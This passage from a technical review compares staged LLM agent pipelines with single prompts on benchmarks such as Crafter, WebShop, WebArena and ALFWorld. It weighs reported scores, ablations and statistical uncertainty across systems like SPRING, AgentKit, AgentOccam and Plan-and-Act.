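so the summary adds no information but its omissions do no harm. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a similar result for groups of agents that all receive the same evidence: messages between them cannot add any information about the answer. The result assumes that nothing new arrives from outside. It therefore covers reasoning within one pass, but not a click that opens the product description.

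Both results also apply to an ideal reader. A real model may miss a price in a long page but find it in a short summary. It may also do better with several calls because they give it more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that it cannot be determined mathematically whether a real model uses a given number of tokens better in one call or several.

Tran and Kiela tested how degraded the context has to be before stages help. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B questions that require four linked facts, with a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens. One version answered in a single call, while the other divided the limit among a sequence of steps set by a planner and combined the results in a final stage. The single call did better when random words replaced 30% of the context, and the sequence did better at 70%. When Tran and Kiela instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single call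 stayed ahead at every level, though by less than with clean input. Web pages contain plenty of irrelevant text but few random words, so this experiment gives little support for using stages to read them.

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the information loss directly by running two versions of the same pipelines on mathematics problems. In the strict version, each stage after the first read only the previous stage's output. In the full version, every stage also read the original problem. On a four-stage pipeline, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of one problem set in the strict version and 55.5% in the full version. Of the 20 models tested on this pipeline, 17 did measurably better in the full version.

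A control experiment on another problem set ruled out prompt length alone as the explanation. Bu and colleagues blanked out the repeated problem, keeping its layout and at most one word, and the results did not improve.

Even so, a single call to gemma-3-12B solved 79.5%, 24 points more than the full pipeline. Every stage of that pipeline had the problem statement, so a missing statement cannot explain those 24 points. Across all cases in which a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline, showing the problem again recovered a median of 63% of the difference.

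The wording of a summary prompt can greatly affect how much a model gains from seeing the problem again. In a three-stage pipeline, one prompt required a list of "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". Showing the problem again then raised gemma-3-12B's score by 36.5 points. When Bu and colleagues added "every relationship stated between them" to the prompt, the gain fell to 7.0 points, because the summary had kept more of what later stages needed. The sneaker summary has the same flaw as summaries from the first prompt, since it lists colours and prices without the link between them.

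If only one stage can reread the original, it should be one after the lossy summary. In another pipeline, giving the problem to the stage just after the summary recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that gemma-3-12B gained when every stage had it. Giving it to the stage before the summary lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The direction was the same for all seven models. The summary can still discard what a better-informed early stage produces.

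These experiments used open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, and mathematics is an unusually harsh test because losing one relationship can make an answer wrong. On the one non-mathematical task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller. Repeating the problem used only a median of 1.17 times the tokens, but repeating a long web page for every stage would use more.

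A stage can also lack information because the agent's code removed it before any stage could read it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how this code shortens tool results to fit a size limit. If the code keeps only the beginning of a result, facts that appear after the cutoff are lost. Rereading the "original" observation does not help if the product details have already been cut.

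### SPRING's nine questions

SPRING avoids most of this loss. Its prompts are structured much like AgentKit's. In each one, Wu and colleagues include the game instructions extracted from Hafner's paper, the last two observations and the answers to the questions it directly depends on, but no older observations or other answers.

The nine questions, slightly reworded, are:

1. Which objects are in view, what does each provide, and what does it require?
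2. What was the player's last action?
3. Does the player meet the requirements for each object?
4. Did the last action succeed, and if not, why?
5. Which three subtasks should the player follow, and how urgent is each?
6. What does the top subtask require, and what should the player do first?
7. Which five actions should the player take, what does each require, and how urgent is it?
8. Does the player meet the requirements for each of these actions?
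9. Which executable action is best?

Question 8, for example, needs the list of actions from question 7. In the published game log, the model answers question 4 eighth, after choosing subtasks and actions. If it detects a failure at that point, the failure can still influence the final choice but not the subtasks already chosen in that pass.

The log also shows the benefit of giving later prompts the raw observation. At the game's second step, the answer to question 3 includes a wooden sword that the player does not have, but this error does not affect the action. The list of actions still includes making a wooden sword, and the answer to question 8 rules that out because there is no table nearby and no wood in the inventory.

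Wu and colleagues compared SPRING with simpler ways of prompting GPT-4. Each version had the full instructions and played five games. The ± values are standard deviations.

| Version | Questions per step | Deepest achievement level | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine questions with dependencies | 9 | 6 | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| Free step-by-step reasoning, then an action | 2 | 5 | 7.3 ± 4.4 |
| The same nine questions in a flat list | 9 | 4 | 4.3 ± 3.9 |
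| Only the final question | 1 | 2 | 2.4 ± 1.3 |

An agent that acts at random gets a reward of about 2.1, so asking directly for the best action was almost useless.

The flat list is the most informative comparison because it keeps the same questions but includes more text with the later ones. Each question comes with all the earlier questions and answers, much as it would in a single conversation. GPT-4 did far worse with the flat list, even though the extra text could only help an ideal reader. Wu and colleagues observed that its later answers failed to take earlier ones into account. For example, it might answer early on that mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, then choose an action without considering that requirement.

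The flat list also did worse than free reasoning, despite having nine questions instead of two, so more questions did not guarantee better play. This difference of 3.0 points of reward is uncertain, however, because both versions varied so much over five games that it is only about 1.1 times its standard error. The difference of 8.0 points between the flat list and the version with dependencies is about 4.5 times its standard error and much harder to attribute to luck.

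In other runs, removing SPRING's instructions lowered the reward more than removing the dependencies had. With all nine questions but no instructions, the reward was 0.5 ± 0.2, lower than for random play. With only the list of actions and their requirements, it was 8.2 ± 0.2.

Wu and colleagues also deleted two lines stating that a player must be near a table to make a wooden pickaxe, which eleven later achievements require. The reward dropped to 9.4 ± 1.8. After failing to make the pickaxe, the agent tried to make a sword instead and eventually guessed the missing requirement. The questions helped it recover, but it lost time on the false start.

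With GPT-3.5-turbo as the base model, the full pipeline achieved only 3.3 ± 2.9. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker ability to follow detailed instructions. Dividing the decision into small questions did not make up for that weakness, which counts against the idea that pipelines mainly help weaker models.

This evidence comes from one game, prompting habits from 2023 for at most two model families, and questions that the same team designed for that game. The main result also depended on the model version. In AgentKit, Wu and colleagues reran SPRING with GPT-4-turbo and got a reward of 7.1 ± 3.4 instead of 12.3. The pipeline still scored higher than chain-of-thought prompting with the same model, which reached 3.9 ± 1.6. Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4-turbo is worse at spatial reasoning, and that its more consistent answers leave it stuck when the instructions are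 inaccurate.

### How much history should a prompt include?

Irrelevant text still lowers the scores of later models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting material to eleven sets of test questions and tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 with clean input to 70.8 with an unrelated document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with misleading text written to resemble the question. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, the unrelated chat history reduced its score from 74.8 to 40.0.

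Lee and colleagues also tested agents that plan in several steps and use tools. These agents did better than the plain model when the input was clean but worse when it contained distracting material, apparently because they relied on that material and carried it into later steps. Adding stages does not protect an agent if each stage receives the same distracting text.

That text is also hard to filter out. In *No More, No Less* (2026), which tests agents that use the command line, MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distracting instructions unrelated to the task, but only 50% of those closely related to it. A summary stage may therefore remove the harmless text and keep the text most likely to mislead. The damage can also build up slowly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) finds that removing irrelevant documents improved scores by 2–8% by the end of a long series of edits, but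 by less at the start.

An agent's own past successes can also distract it. In another experiment on the 50 ALFWorld tasks, Wen and colleagues kept the rule checker on and varied how the agent used its successful training runs. One version retrieved whole runs from similar tasks. Two others first wrote a plan for the current task, called a blueprint, that divided it into stages. One of these two still retrieved runs by task, while the other retrieved only the actions that matched the current stage.

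| What the agent received | Tasks solved out of 50 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No past runs | 45 | 21.2 |
| Whole past runs | 42 | 21.6 |
| Blueprint and runs from similar tasks | 46 | 16.4 |
| Blueprint and actions for the current stage | 47 | 16.2 |

Giving the agent whole runs as examples worked slightly worse than giving it none, perhaps because most of a run concerns stages other than the one the agent is in. But the gap is three tasks, and retrieving by stage beat retrieving by task by a single task. The drop of about five steps per attempt is more convincing, and it came with the blueprint, before retrieval changed. Wen and colleagues did not use stage-wise retrieval in a crafting game because the recipes differed too much from task to task.

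*Agent Capsules* (2026) tests a simpler restriction, in which each agent in a chain reads only the previous agent's output. Compared with passing on all earlier outputs, this raised quality from 0.673 to about 0.76 in one chain and from 0.788 to about 0.82 in another, with no measurable loss elsewhere. It saved only 2–3% of tokens on the long chain, because most of the text those agents read came from tools.

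The best reason to withhold text from a prompt may be that it contains the model's own earlier mistakes. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) studies conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit and the assistant makes a wrong guess early on. The method adds a two-stage analysis. The first stage works out what the user wants from the user's messages alone, and the second compares the assistant's work with that. On difficult mathematics conversations, the analysis raised accuracy from 60% to 80%. Accuracy fell to 40% when the first stage could also read the assistant's messages, and was 55% when a single prompt did both jobs with the full conversation.

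These are single trials on small sets of hard cases, but the three versions of the analysis ranked in the same order on code problems. The second stage seems to have treated the first stage's contaminated answer as fact. Leaving the assistant's messages out of the prompt closed the gap, but instructing the model to rely only on the user's messages did not. A declared dependency lets a designer control which messages a prompt includes.

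The same approach failed when the assistant's messages contained facts that existed nowhere else. In simulated telephone support, the results of diagnostic checks appeared only in those messages. With the full history, three models succeeded on 68% to 79% of tasks. Without the assistant's messages, all three scored 0%, because they kept repeating checks whose results they could no longer see. The two-stage analysis avoided this failure but did no better than the full history. Withholding a model's old reasoning is therefore safer than withholding its old observations, but it is practical only if the agent's code stores the two separately.

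## How much better do whole pipelines perform than a single prompt?

Complete pipelines usually score much higher than the single prompts their designers compare them with, sometimes three times as high. But part of that gap often comes from a stronger base model, extra information or a weak baseline rather than from the stages. When researchers kept the base model the same, a single prompt sometimes matched or beat the more elaborate agent.

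### AgentKit on Crafter

Wu and colleagues ran their Crafter agent for three games and compared it with several other players:

| Player | Base model | Average reward | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 14.3 ± 2.3 | 50.5% |
| AgentKit | GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo | 12.8 ± 2.1 | 20.6% |
| SPRING | GPT-4 | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 27.3% |
| SPRING | GPT-4-turbo | 7.1 ± 3.4 | 7.7% |
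| Chain-of-thought prompt | GPT-4-turbo | 3.9 ± 1.6 | – |
| Random actions | – | 2.1 ± 1.3 | 1.6% |

AgentKit earned more than three times the reward of the chain-of-thought prompt. If the ± values are standard deviations and the prompt was also run for three games, the 8.9-point difference is almost six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The 5.7-point lead over SPRING on GPT-4-turbo is about 2.5 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not statistically significant with so few games. The half-point lead over SPRING on GPT-4 is little evidence that AgentKit is better.

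The difference in base models is a bigger problem than the sample size. SPRING's reward was 5.2 points higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-4-turbo, a gap nearly as large as AgentKit's lead over SPRING with GPT-4-turbo. AgentKit sends some of its calls to GPT-4, so we can't attribute all of that lead to its extra stages.

In the table, only SPRING and the chain-of-thought prompt are compared on the same base model, GPT-4-turbo. SPRING leads by about 1.5 standard errors if each played three games. Its earlier lead of 5.0 points over free reasoning on GPT-4 is somewhat firmer evidence that the structure helps.

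AgentKit also has a much longer memory of the game than SPRING, whose prompts include only the last two observations. A single prompt containing AgentKit's records might have earned much more than 3.9, but Wu and colleagues did not test one. They also report no runs with individual stages removed, and they analyze the modules in only one game, the one in which the agent learns how much wood a table needs. The reward of 12.8 therefore reflects the combined effect of the stages, memory, hand-written prompts and mixed models.

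A comparison with reinforcement learning has a similar limit. DreamerV3, an agent that learns by trial and error, earned 11.7 after a million steps of practice. AgentKit did slightly better without that practice, but it received a manual and text descriptions of the game.

### Why the reward and the score disagree

AgentKit earns a slightly higher reward than SPRING on GPT-4, but its score is 6.7 percentage points lower. The reward depends mainly on how many achievements an agent unlocks per game. The score also depends on how widely those unlocks are spread across the 22 achievements.

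Suppose one agent unlocks the same 13 achievements in each of three games and never unlocks the other nine. Its score is

$$\exp\left(\tfrac{13}{22}\ln 101\right) - 1 \approx 14.3\%.$$

Another agent unlocks 12 achievements every time, plus a different extra one in each game. It also averages 13 per game, so its reward is the same apart from changes in health. But three more achievements now have a success rate of 33%, and its score is

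$$\exp\left(\tfrac{12\ln 101 + 3\ln 34.3}{22}\right) - 1 \approx 19.1\%.$$

This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that SPRING tends to randomly unlock less important achievements, such as eating a plant or collecting a sapling. They add that this raises the score without affecting the reward. That can't be literally true, because every first unlock adds 1 to the reward. SPRING must have offset these extra unlocks by missing other achievements or losing more health.

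The number of games may also account for some of the difference, since AgentKit's score covers three games and SPRING's runs with GPT-4 covered five. An achievement that an agent unlocks in 10% of games has a 27% chance of appearing at least once in three games and a 41% chance in five. Zeros lower the score so much that it tends to come out too low when there are few games.

Wu and colleagues infer from the difference in scores that AgentKit is more consistent than SPRING. For reward, this is true only in the comparison with SPRING on GPT-4-turbo. SPRING's reward on GPT-4 varied much less from game to game than AgentKit's.

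### AgentKit on WebShop

The six-stage shopping agent had a task score of 70.2% with GPT-4 and 69.4% with GPT-4-turbo on the first 100 tasks. ReAct's published score was 66.6%. The gain over ReAct was 3.6 percentage points with GPT-4, a relative increase of 5.4%, which Wu and colleagues describe as a 5% improvement. With GPT-4-turbo, the gain was 2.8 points, or 4.2% in relative terms.

ReAct's score comes from PaLM-540B, an older Google model, so the two systems differ in both base model and scaffold. A gain of about three points could easily come from the model alone. The closest comparison is with AgentBench, a set of tests for language-model agents, where the better of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored 64.1%. AgentKit's lead over that score is larger, at 5.3 to 6.1 points, but the prompts and possibly the tasks were still different.

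The sample is also small for such a narrow margin. If rewards on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for this kind of measure, the standard error over 100 tasks would be 3 points.

AgentKit reached its score using a manual instead of the worked examples that earlier agents needed. This shows that a pipeline can replace examples with written instructions, but not that six prompts work better than one prompt with the same manual.

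### One prompt against six roles on WebArena

*WebPilot*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, divides the work of a web agent among six prompted roles. A planner splits the task into subtasks. For each subtask, an explorer proposes an action and a verifier checks that it is valid and new. After the action, an appraiser gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for how well the action worked and how promising the new page looks. A controller decides whether the subtask is complete and, if not, writes a reflection for the next attempt. An extractor collects information along the way. WebPilot goes beyond a staged pipeline by running all of this inside a tree search, which lets the agent return to an earlier point and try another branch.

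*AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single prompt and changes only what the model reads and which actions it can choose. It removes actions that models misuse, such as hovering, switching tabs and typing in web addresses. The model receives the whole page instead of scrolling through it, with duplicate labels merged and tables in a more compact format. At each step, the model marks the page elements that matter, and later prompts include only those elements and their neighbours from that page.

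Both teams report results for a plain agent, which helps because they used different base models:

| Agent | Base model | WebArena tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | GPT-4o | 13.1% |
| WebPilot | GPT-4o | 37.2% |
| Plain agent | GPT-4-Turbo | 16.5% |
| SteP | GPT-4-Turbo | 33.3% |
| AgentOccam | GPT-4-Turbo | 43.1% |
| AgentOccam with a judge | GPT-4-Turbo | 45.7% |

WebPilot gained 24.1 points over its plain agent, and AgentOccam gained 26.6 points without any extra model calls per step. The plain agent was evidently so weak that very different changes could more than double its success rate. A pipeline's lead over such a baseline is weak evidence that the task needs a pipeline.

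The direct comparison between AgentOccam (43.1%) and WebPilot (37.2%) is less certain. Yang and colleagues took WebPilot's score from its paper because the code was not yet available. They also corrected faulty WebArena checks for their own runs, but they report that AgentOccam stays ahead even when every task with a changed check counts as a failure.

AgentOccam's lead also varies by site. WebPilot did better on the forum (65.1% against 61.3%) and slightly better on the code-hosting site. AgentOccam's largest advantage was on the shop-management site, where it solved 45.6% of tasks and WebPilot solved 24.7%. That site accounts for about 38 tasks of AgentOccam's overall lead of 48.

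The comparison with SteP is cleaner because Yang and colleagues reran it with the same base model, websites and corrected checks as AgentOccam. SteP combines 14 human-written strategies for WebArena's sites. AgentOccam beat it by almost ten points, and adding SteP's strategies to AgentOccam lowered its success rate to 41.1%. With the strategies added, success rose by 5.9 points on the shopping site but fell by 9.3 points on the shop-management site and 10.4 on the forum. In one forum task, a tip about finding the full list of forums kept leading the agent away from a suitable forum it had already found.

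Adding a judge stage helped a little. The model lists several possible actions, and a second call to GPT-4-Turbo picks the best one. This raised the success rate by 2.6 points, or about 21 tasks, partly because the agent no longer rushed into posting on the wrong forum. Improving the inputs and actions raised it far more.

Yang and colleagues also added their changes one at a time on a subset of 190 tasks. Removing the troublesome actions raised success from 14.2% to 25.8% with GPT-4-Turbo and from 11.6% to 23.2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Showing full pages, simplifying them and including only selected history raised success further, to 36.8% with GPT-4-Turbo and 32.1% with Gemini.

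The last change gave the model two planning actions, one to start a subplan and one to abandon it. Success rose by another 7.4 points with GPT-4-Turbo, but only 1.6 with Gemini. The larger gain equals 14 of the 190 tasks, even though GPT-4-Turbo used the planning actions only 15 times across all of them. It also went back a page 123 times, up from 24. The new instructions may have made the agent more willing to go back, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

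WebPilot's ablation is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 tasks that the full system had already solved, so its score on them is 100% by definition. Without the planner, it solved 48% of the tasks that involved finding information and 24% of those that involved changing something on a site. Such large drops suggest that the planner matters. But the full system would probably have failed some of these tasks on a second run, and the sample excludes any tasks that the full system failed but a simpler version could have solved.

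### WebArena in early 2026

By January 2026, the best agents succeeded on more than 70% of WebArena tasks, and some of them used stages. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6%, then the top result on the leaderboard. A planner reads a screenshot, a to-do list and earlier feedback, and writes an instruction. A "grounder" turns the instruction into a click or keystroke at a specific place on the screen. A reflector compares the page before and after the action and takes notes, and a summariser writes the final answer. The grounder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B that the team trained further, and the other three stages use Gemini 3 Pro.

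ColorBrowserAgent on GPT-5 came second at 71.2%, about three tasks behind the leader, a gap far smaller than the number of faulty checks in WebArena. An entry by GBOX AI, which lists the coding agent Claude Code as its backbone, scored 68.0%. Guo and colleagues do not describe its scaffold, so it is unclear whether it counts as a plain agent. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent, scored 58.1%.

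OpAgent's result does not show how much the four stages contribute, because Guo and colleagues give no score for Gemini 3 Pro with a single prompt. They report 38.1% for a single model, but that model is the much smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, trained on the test instructions, and a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. OpAgent also has hand-written tips for each website, which the single model lacks. The 33.5-point gap therefore reflects the stronger base model and the tips as well as the stages.

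There is better evidence that scaffold design matters. *WebOperator* (2025) presents a tree-search agent built on GPT-4o, as WebPilot was. Guo and colleagues report that it solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks, 17.4 points more than WebPilot. This gap between two elaborate agents with the same base model is larger than the gap between many pipelines and their baselines.

### Household tasks and simulated kitchens

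ALFWorld is now too easy to separate the best agents by much. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, reached 97% with both Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. Their system, GiG, maps objects and their relations as the agent explores, and warns the model when the agent returns to an earlier state. Ordinary code and a small neural network handle the map and the warnings. Because GiG still calls the language model only once per step, its result is evidence for better memory rather than for a longer chain of prompts.

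One of its baselines, ReCAP, is closer to a staged pipeline. It has the model split a task into subtasks repeatedly, keeps them in a tree, and goes back up the tree after a failure. Li and colleagues also tested the agents in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen in which they prepare sandwiches, burgers and soups. In the harder version, cooking takes time, so a good agent does something else while it waits. Each version has 100 tasks. These are the percentages solved, with GiG's store of past successes switched off:

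| Environment | Base model | ReAct | ReCAP | GiG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-235B | 61 | 89 | 97 |
| Kitchen without waiting | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 71 | 93 |
| Kitchen without waiting | DeepSeek-R1 | 53 | 72 | 91 |
| Kitchen without waiting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen with waiting | Qwen3-235B | 31 | 35 | 72 |
| Kitchen with waiting | DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 27 | 59 |
| Kitchen with waiting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 21 | 66 |

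Whether ReCAP beats ReAct depends on the base model. In the kitchen with waiting, ReCAP scored 11 points higher than ReAct with DeepSeek-R1 but 39 points lower with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and colleagues argue that a tree of subtasks suits this kitchen badly because the agent must finish one subtask before starting the next. That can't be the whole explanation, since ReCAP was slightly ahead of ReAct with the other two models. GiG's lead also depends on the base model, since with Gemini it shrinks to six points in one kitchen and disappears in the other.

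GiG has an advantage in the kitchens that is unrelated to how it divides the work. Before each decision, its code applies the game's own rules and shows the model what every permitted action would do, whereas ReAct has to guess. In a Qwen3-235B ablation whose figures match the kitchen without waiting, the agent scored 80% with this lookahead alone and 97% once loop warnings and past successes were added. The 80% already comes from an improved agent, since a plain one scored 74%.

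ALFWorld has no such lookahead, so the rise from 61% to 97% is more impressive there. But 61% is low for a 2025 model with ReAct. Yao and colleagues' best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the same test games in 2022, and Wen and colleagues' GPT-4o agent solved 76.9% before they added guidance or rule checks. The baseline's set-up can evidently change the result by 10 or 15 points.

*BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory system for household agents on EB-ALFRED, where agents receive images instead of ALFWorld's text. Averaged over six groups of 50 tasks, the system raised GPT-4o's success rate from 56.3% to 75.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 64.0% to 74.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 62.3% to 75.3%, gains of 10.7 to 18.7 points.

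GPT-4o solved 64% of the 50 tasks in the basic group without memory. Adding recent steps, records of past tasks and written guidelines together raised this to 76%, a gain of six tasks. Adding a feedback mechanism raised it to 82%, a gain of three more.

BrainMem's memory carries over from one task to the next. When the agent fails, it retries the task with feedback, and the model writes down what it has learned. The retries don't count towards the score, but the agent can use their lessons in later tasks. BrainMem therefore learns during the test, while the plain model starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. A pipeline that only divides each decision into stages would not have this advantage.

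Ma and colleagues also compared six agents built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and four of them did no better on long tasks than the plain model, which solved 34%. Voyager and Cradle each solved 32%, RoboOS 12% and Reflexion 10%. Only the two agents with the most extensive memory did better, with RoboMemory solving 66% and BrainMem 74%.

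## When does a separate planning stage help the stage that acts?

A separate planner helps when its plans fit the environment, the actor can carry them out, and the agent revises them as it learns more. Otherwise, planning can lower the agent's success rate. On WebArena-Lite, an actor fine-tuned to work alone solved 36% of the tasks, while one fine-tuned to work with a planner solved 17% when the model writing the plans had not been fine-tuned.

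### One task, three kinds of planning

*PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of using a map website to find how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The planner writes seven steps: search for libraries at CMU, select one from the results, open the directions tool, enter the museum as the start, enter the library as the destination, choose walking and read off the time. The actor searches for "Library at CMU", and the site returns no results.

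**With a fixed plan**, the planner runs once, before the first action. The actor's next step is still to select a library from the results, even though there are none. It can see the empty page, so it may try another search without help from the plan. It may also repeat the failed search, or move on and enter a library it has made up.

**With replanning after every action**, the planner reads the new page and the earlier plans and actions, then writes a new plan. In this example, the new plan is to search for libraries near CMU, get walking directions to each and report the closest. This lets the agent continue, but the new plan changes the task. A library near the university may not belong to it, and the user did not ask for the closest one. The planner also runs again after every later click, even when the click works as expected.

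**With replanning on a trigger**, the planner runs again only when a check detects a failure. After the first search, the agent might check whether the page lists any libraries. It doesn't, so the planner revises the plan. If nothing else goes wrong, the planner runs only twice. AgentKit's gate is a trigger of this kind. However, the check may need another model call, and if it misses a failure, the agent keeps following the old plan.

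A revised plan can also carry information forward. In another task from Erdogan and colleagues, the agent has to follow the top contributor to a software project. The first plan can't include this person's name, but once the agent has opened the list of contributors, the planner can write the name into the remaining steps, so the agent needs no separate memory for it.

### Training the planner and the actor

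Plan-and-Act, the system that Erdogan and colleagues built, has just two stages, a planner and an actor. In the main experiments, both are copies of Llama-3.3-70B that read web pages as HTML. These are the percentages of WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks that different combinations solved. From the third row on, each row adds to the planner in the row above:

| Planner | Untrained actor | Actor fine-tuned on 1,113 examples | Actor fine-tuned on 923 more |
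|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
| Untrained | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,113 plans | 22.42 | 16.36 | 20.60 |
| Plus plans from new runs | 24.24 | 27.28 | 30.30 |
| Plus 10,000 synthetic plans | 27.10 | 38.18 | 39.40 |
| Plus 5,000 targeted plans | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |
| Plus replanning after every action | 44.24 | 48.48 | 53.94 |
| Plus written reasoning in both stages | – | – | 57.58 |

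Training a planner requires tasks paired with good plans, and no such collection existed for these websites. A strong model can write a plan from the task alone, but without access to the site, its plans often don't match how the site works. Erdogan and colleagues therefore reverse-engineered plans from successful runs:

1. GPT-4o writes new tasks modelled on the training tasks.
2. An existing web agent, WebRL-Llama-3.1-70B, attempts them.
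3. A smaller model judges the outcomes and filters out the failures.
4. GPT-4o reads each successful run and writes a plan that would have led to it, noting which actions belong to which step.

The last step links every part of the plan to actions the agent took in a successful run. To produce training data for replanning, GPT-4o also receives the original plan and the part of the run before the plan needs revision.

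A successful run has about eight actions, so it provides about eight training examples for the actor but only one for the planner. To make up the difference, GPT-4o wrote 10,000 more tasks with plans, modelled on the existing ones, in under an hour. It then wrote another 5,000 aimed at the kinds of task the agent had failed in validation. No agent had carried out any of these 15,000 plans, yet training the planner on them raised the success rate with the first fine-tuned actor from 27.28% to 42.42%.

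### How much comes from training, and how much from structure?

The 36.36% and 17.16% figures come from actors that were trained differently. The actors in the top row learned from runs in ReAct's format, without plans, whereas the fine-tuned actors in the other rows learned to work with a planner. The drop therefore combines a change in the actor's training with the addition of an untrained planner, so it does not show whether such a planner would harm a good actor that had learned to work alone.

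Erdogan and colleagues explain that the untrained planner's plans did not fit the websites and confused the actor. The fine-tuned actor's other results support this explanation, since better plans raised its success rate from 17.16% to 42.42% before any replanning. The fine-tuned actor may also have learned to follow plans too faithfully. When the planner had been trained on only 1,113 plans and had overfitted to its training tasks, the fine-tuned actor solved 16.36% of the tasks and the untrained actor solved 22.42%.

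The column for the untrained actor separates the effects better because the actor stays the same throughout. Adding an untrained planner raised success by 4.4 percentage points, training the planner added 15.4, and replanning added 14.6. Only the first gain comes from adding a planning stage without training. It equals about seven tasks, or 1.2 standard errors if the runs are independent, so it may be due to chance. The gain from replanning also includes the effect of training, because the planner learned from extra examples of revised plans. Erdogan and colleagues report no result for an untrained planner that replans.

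A planner that replans after every action reads the current page each time and describes what to do next, so it makes much of the decision itself. The actor may only have to turn an instruction such as "enter the destination" into typing in the right box. The rise to 44.24% with an untrained actor is therefore strong evidence that a well-trained planner can guide such an actor, but weaker evidence that the agent benefits from looking many steps ahead.

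The comparison with the trained single-prompt agent is also uneven, because that agent never received the 15,000 synthetic plans or any equivalent. WebRL, a single model trained by reinforcement learning, solved 49.1% of the tasks, more than any version of Plan-and-Act with a fixed plan. With replanning and written reasoning, Plan-and-Act led WebRL by 8.5 points, or 14 tasks. The evaluator errors that Gan and colleagues found could shift a score on this test by about as much. Plan-and-Act's new plans also came from WebRL's runs, so its planner builds partly on WebRL's skill.

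The written reasoning in the last row raised success by 3.6 points, or six tasks. With reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter version of Plan-and-Act reached 53.33%, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter version without it. On the full WebArena test, the 70-billion-parameter version solved 45.7% of the tasks, and a version built on the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 48.15%. Without any fine-tuning, AgentOccam with its judge had already matched the 70-billion-parameter version.

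### Plans written before the agent has seen the pages

A fixed plan describes pages that the planner has not yet seen. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) tested how much this matters by running two GPT-4o-mini agents on all 812 WebArena tasks. One chose each action based on the current page. The other first wrote a complete plan based on the task and the starting page, then received that plan in every later prompt as a reminder of its goal.

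To compare the agents' behaviour with a human's, Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 of the tasks themselves and recorded every action. A language model then matched the agents' actions to the human ones.

| Measure | Step-by-step agent | Full-plan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps that the agent also completed | 82% | 58% |
| Intended actions that the agent actually executed | 82% | 89% |
| Actions that repeated the previous one | 21% | 19% |
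| Departures from the human route that the agent recovered from | 36% | 31% |
| Average number of actions | 15.0 | 20.2 |

The full-plan agent was slightly better at executing its intended actions, but it left out many of the steps that people took. It also needed about five more actions per task than the step-by-step agent, while people averaged only 7.9.

In one task, the agent had to find the time needed to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. Its plan was to enter the two universities, click "Go" and note the walking time. The plan left out the step of selecting the walking option, without which the site gives directions for another mode of travel. A person looking at the page notices the setting and changes it. The human record of this task also leaves out a step, the switch back to driving for the trip to the airport, so matching the human steps is an imperfect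 measure of quality.

The reported success rates are less useful because they contradict each other. Shahnovsky and Dror give overall rates of 38.41% for the step-by-step agent and 36.29% for the full-plan agent, but neither agent exceeded 13% on any of the five kinds of website, and an overall rate can't be higher than every rate that goes into it. The lower figures are more plausible for GPT-4o-mini, since WebPilot's plain baseline did only somewhat better with the larger GPT-4o.

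Shahnovsky and Dror recommend full plans for predictable websites, such as online shops and content-management systems, and step-by-step planning where pages change unpredictably. The advice is sensible in principle, but their results by site do not support it. The full-plan agent solved 2.51% of the shopping tasks against 5.00% for the step-by-step agent, and 3.85% of the content-management tasks against 7.69%. The full-plan agent did better on the map site and the forum. With rates this low, the differences are only a handful of tasks on each site.

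### Good plans that the actor cannot carry out

Even a perfect planner can't help much if the actor keeps failing at individual steps. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested this by giving the actor plans based on expert annotations. They evaluated planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 live-website tasks from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark, mainly using GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model.

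When given plans written by humans, the agent completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. Poor plans can't explain these failures, so Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck.

The action logs fit this conclusion. About 34% of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page. When it went directly to a web address, the address did not exist 32% of the time. When the model had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list.

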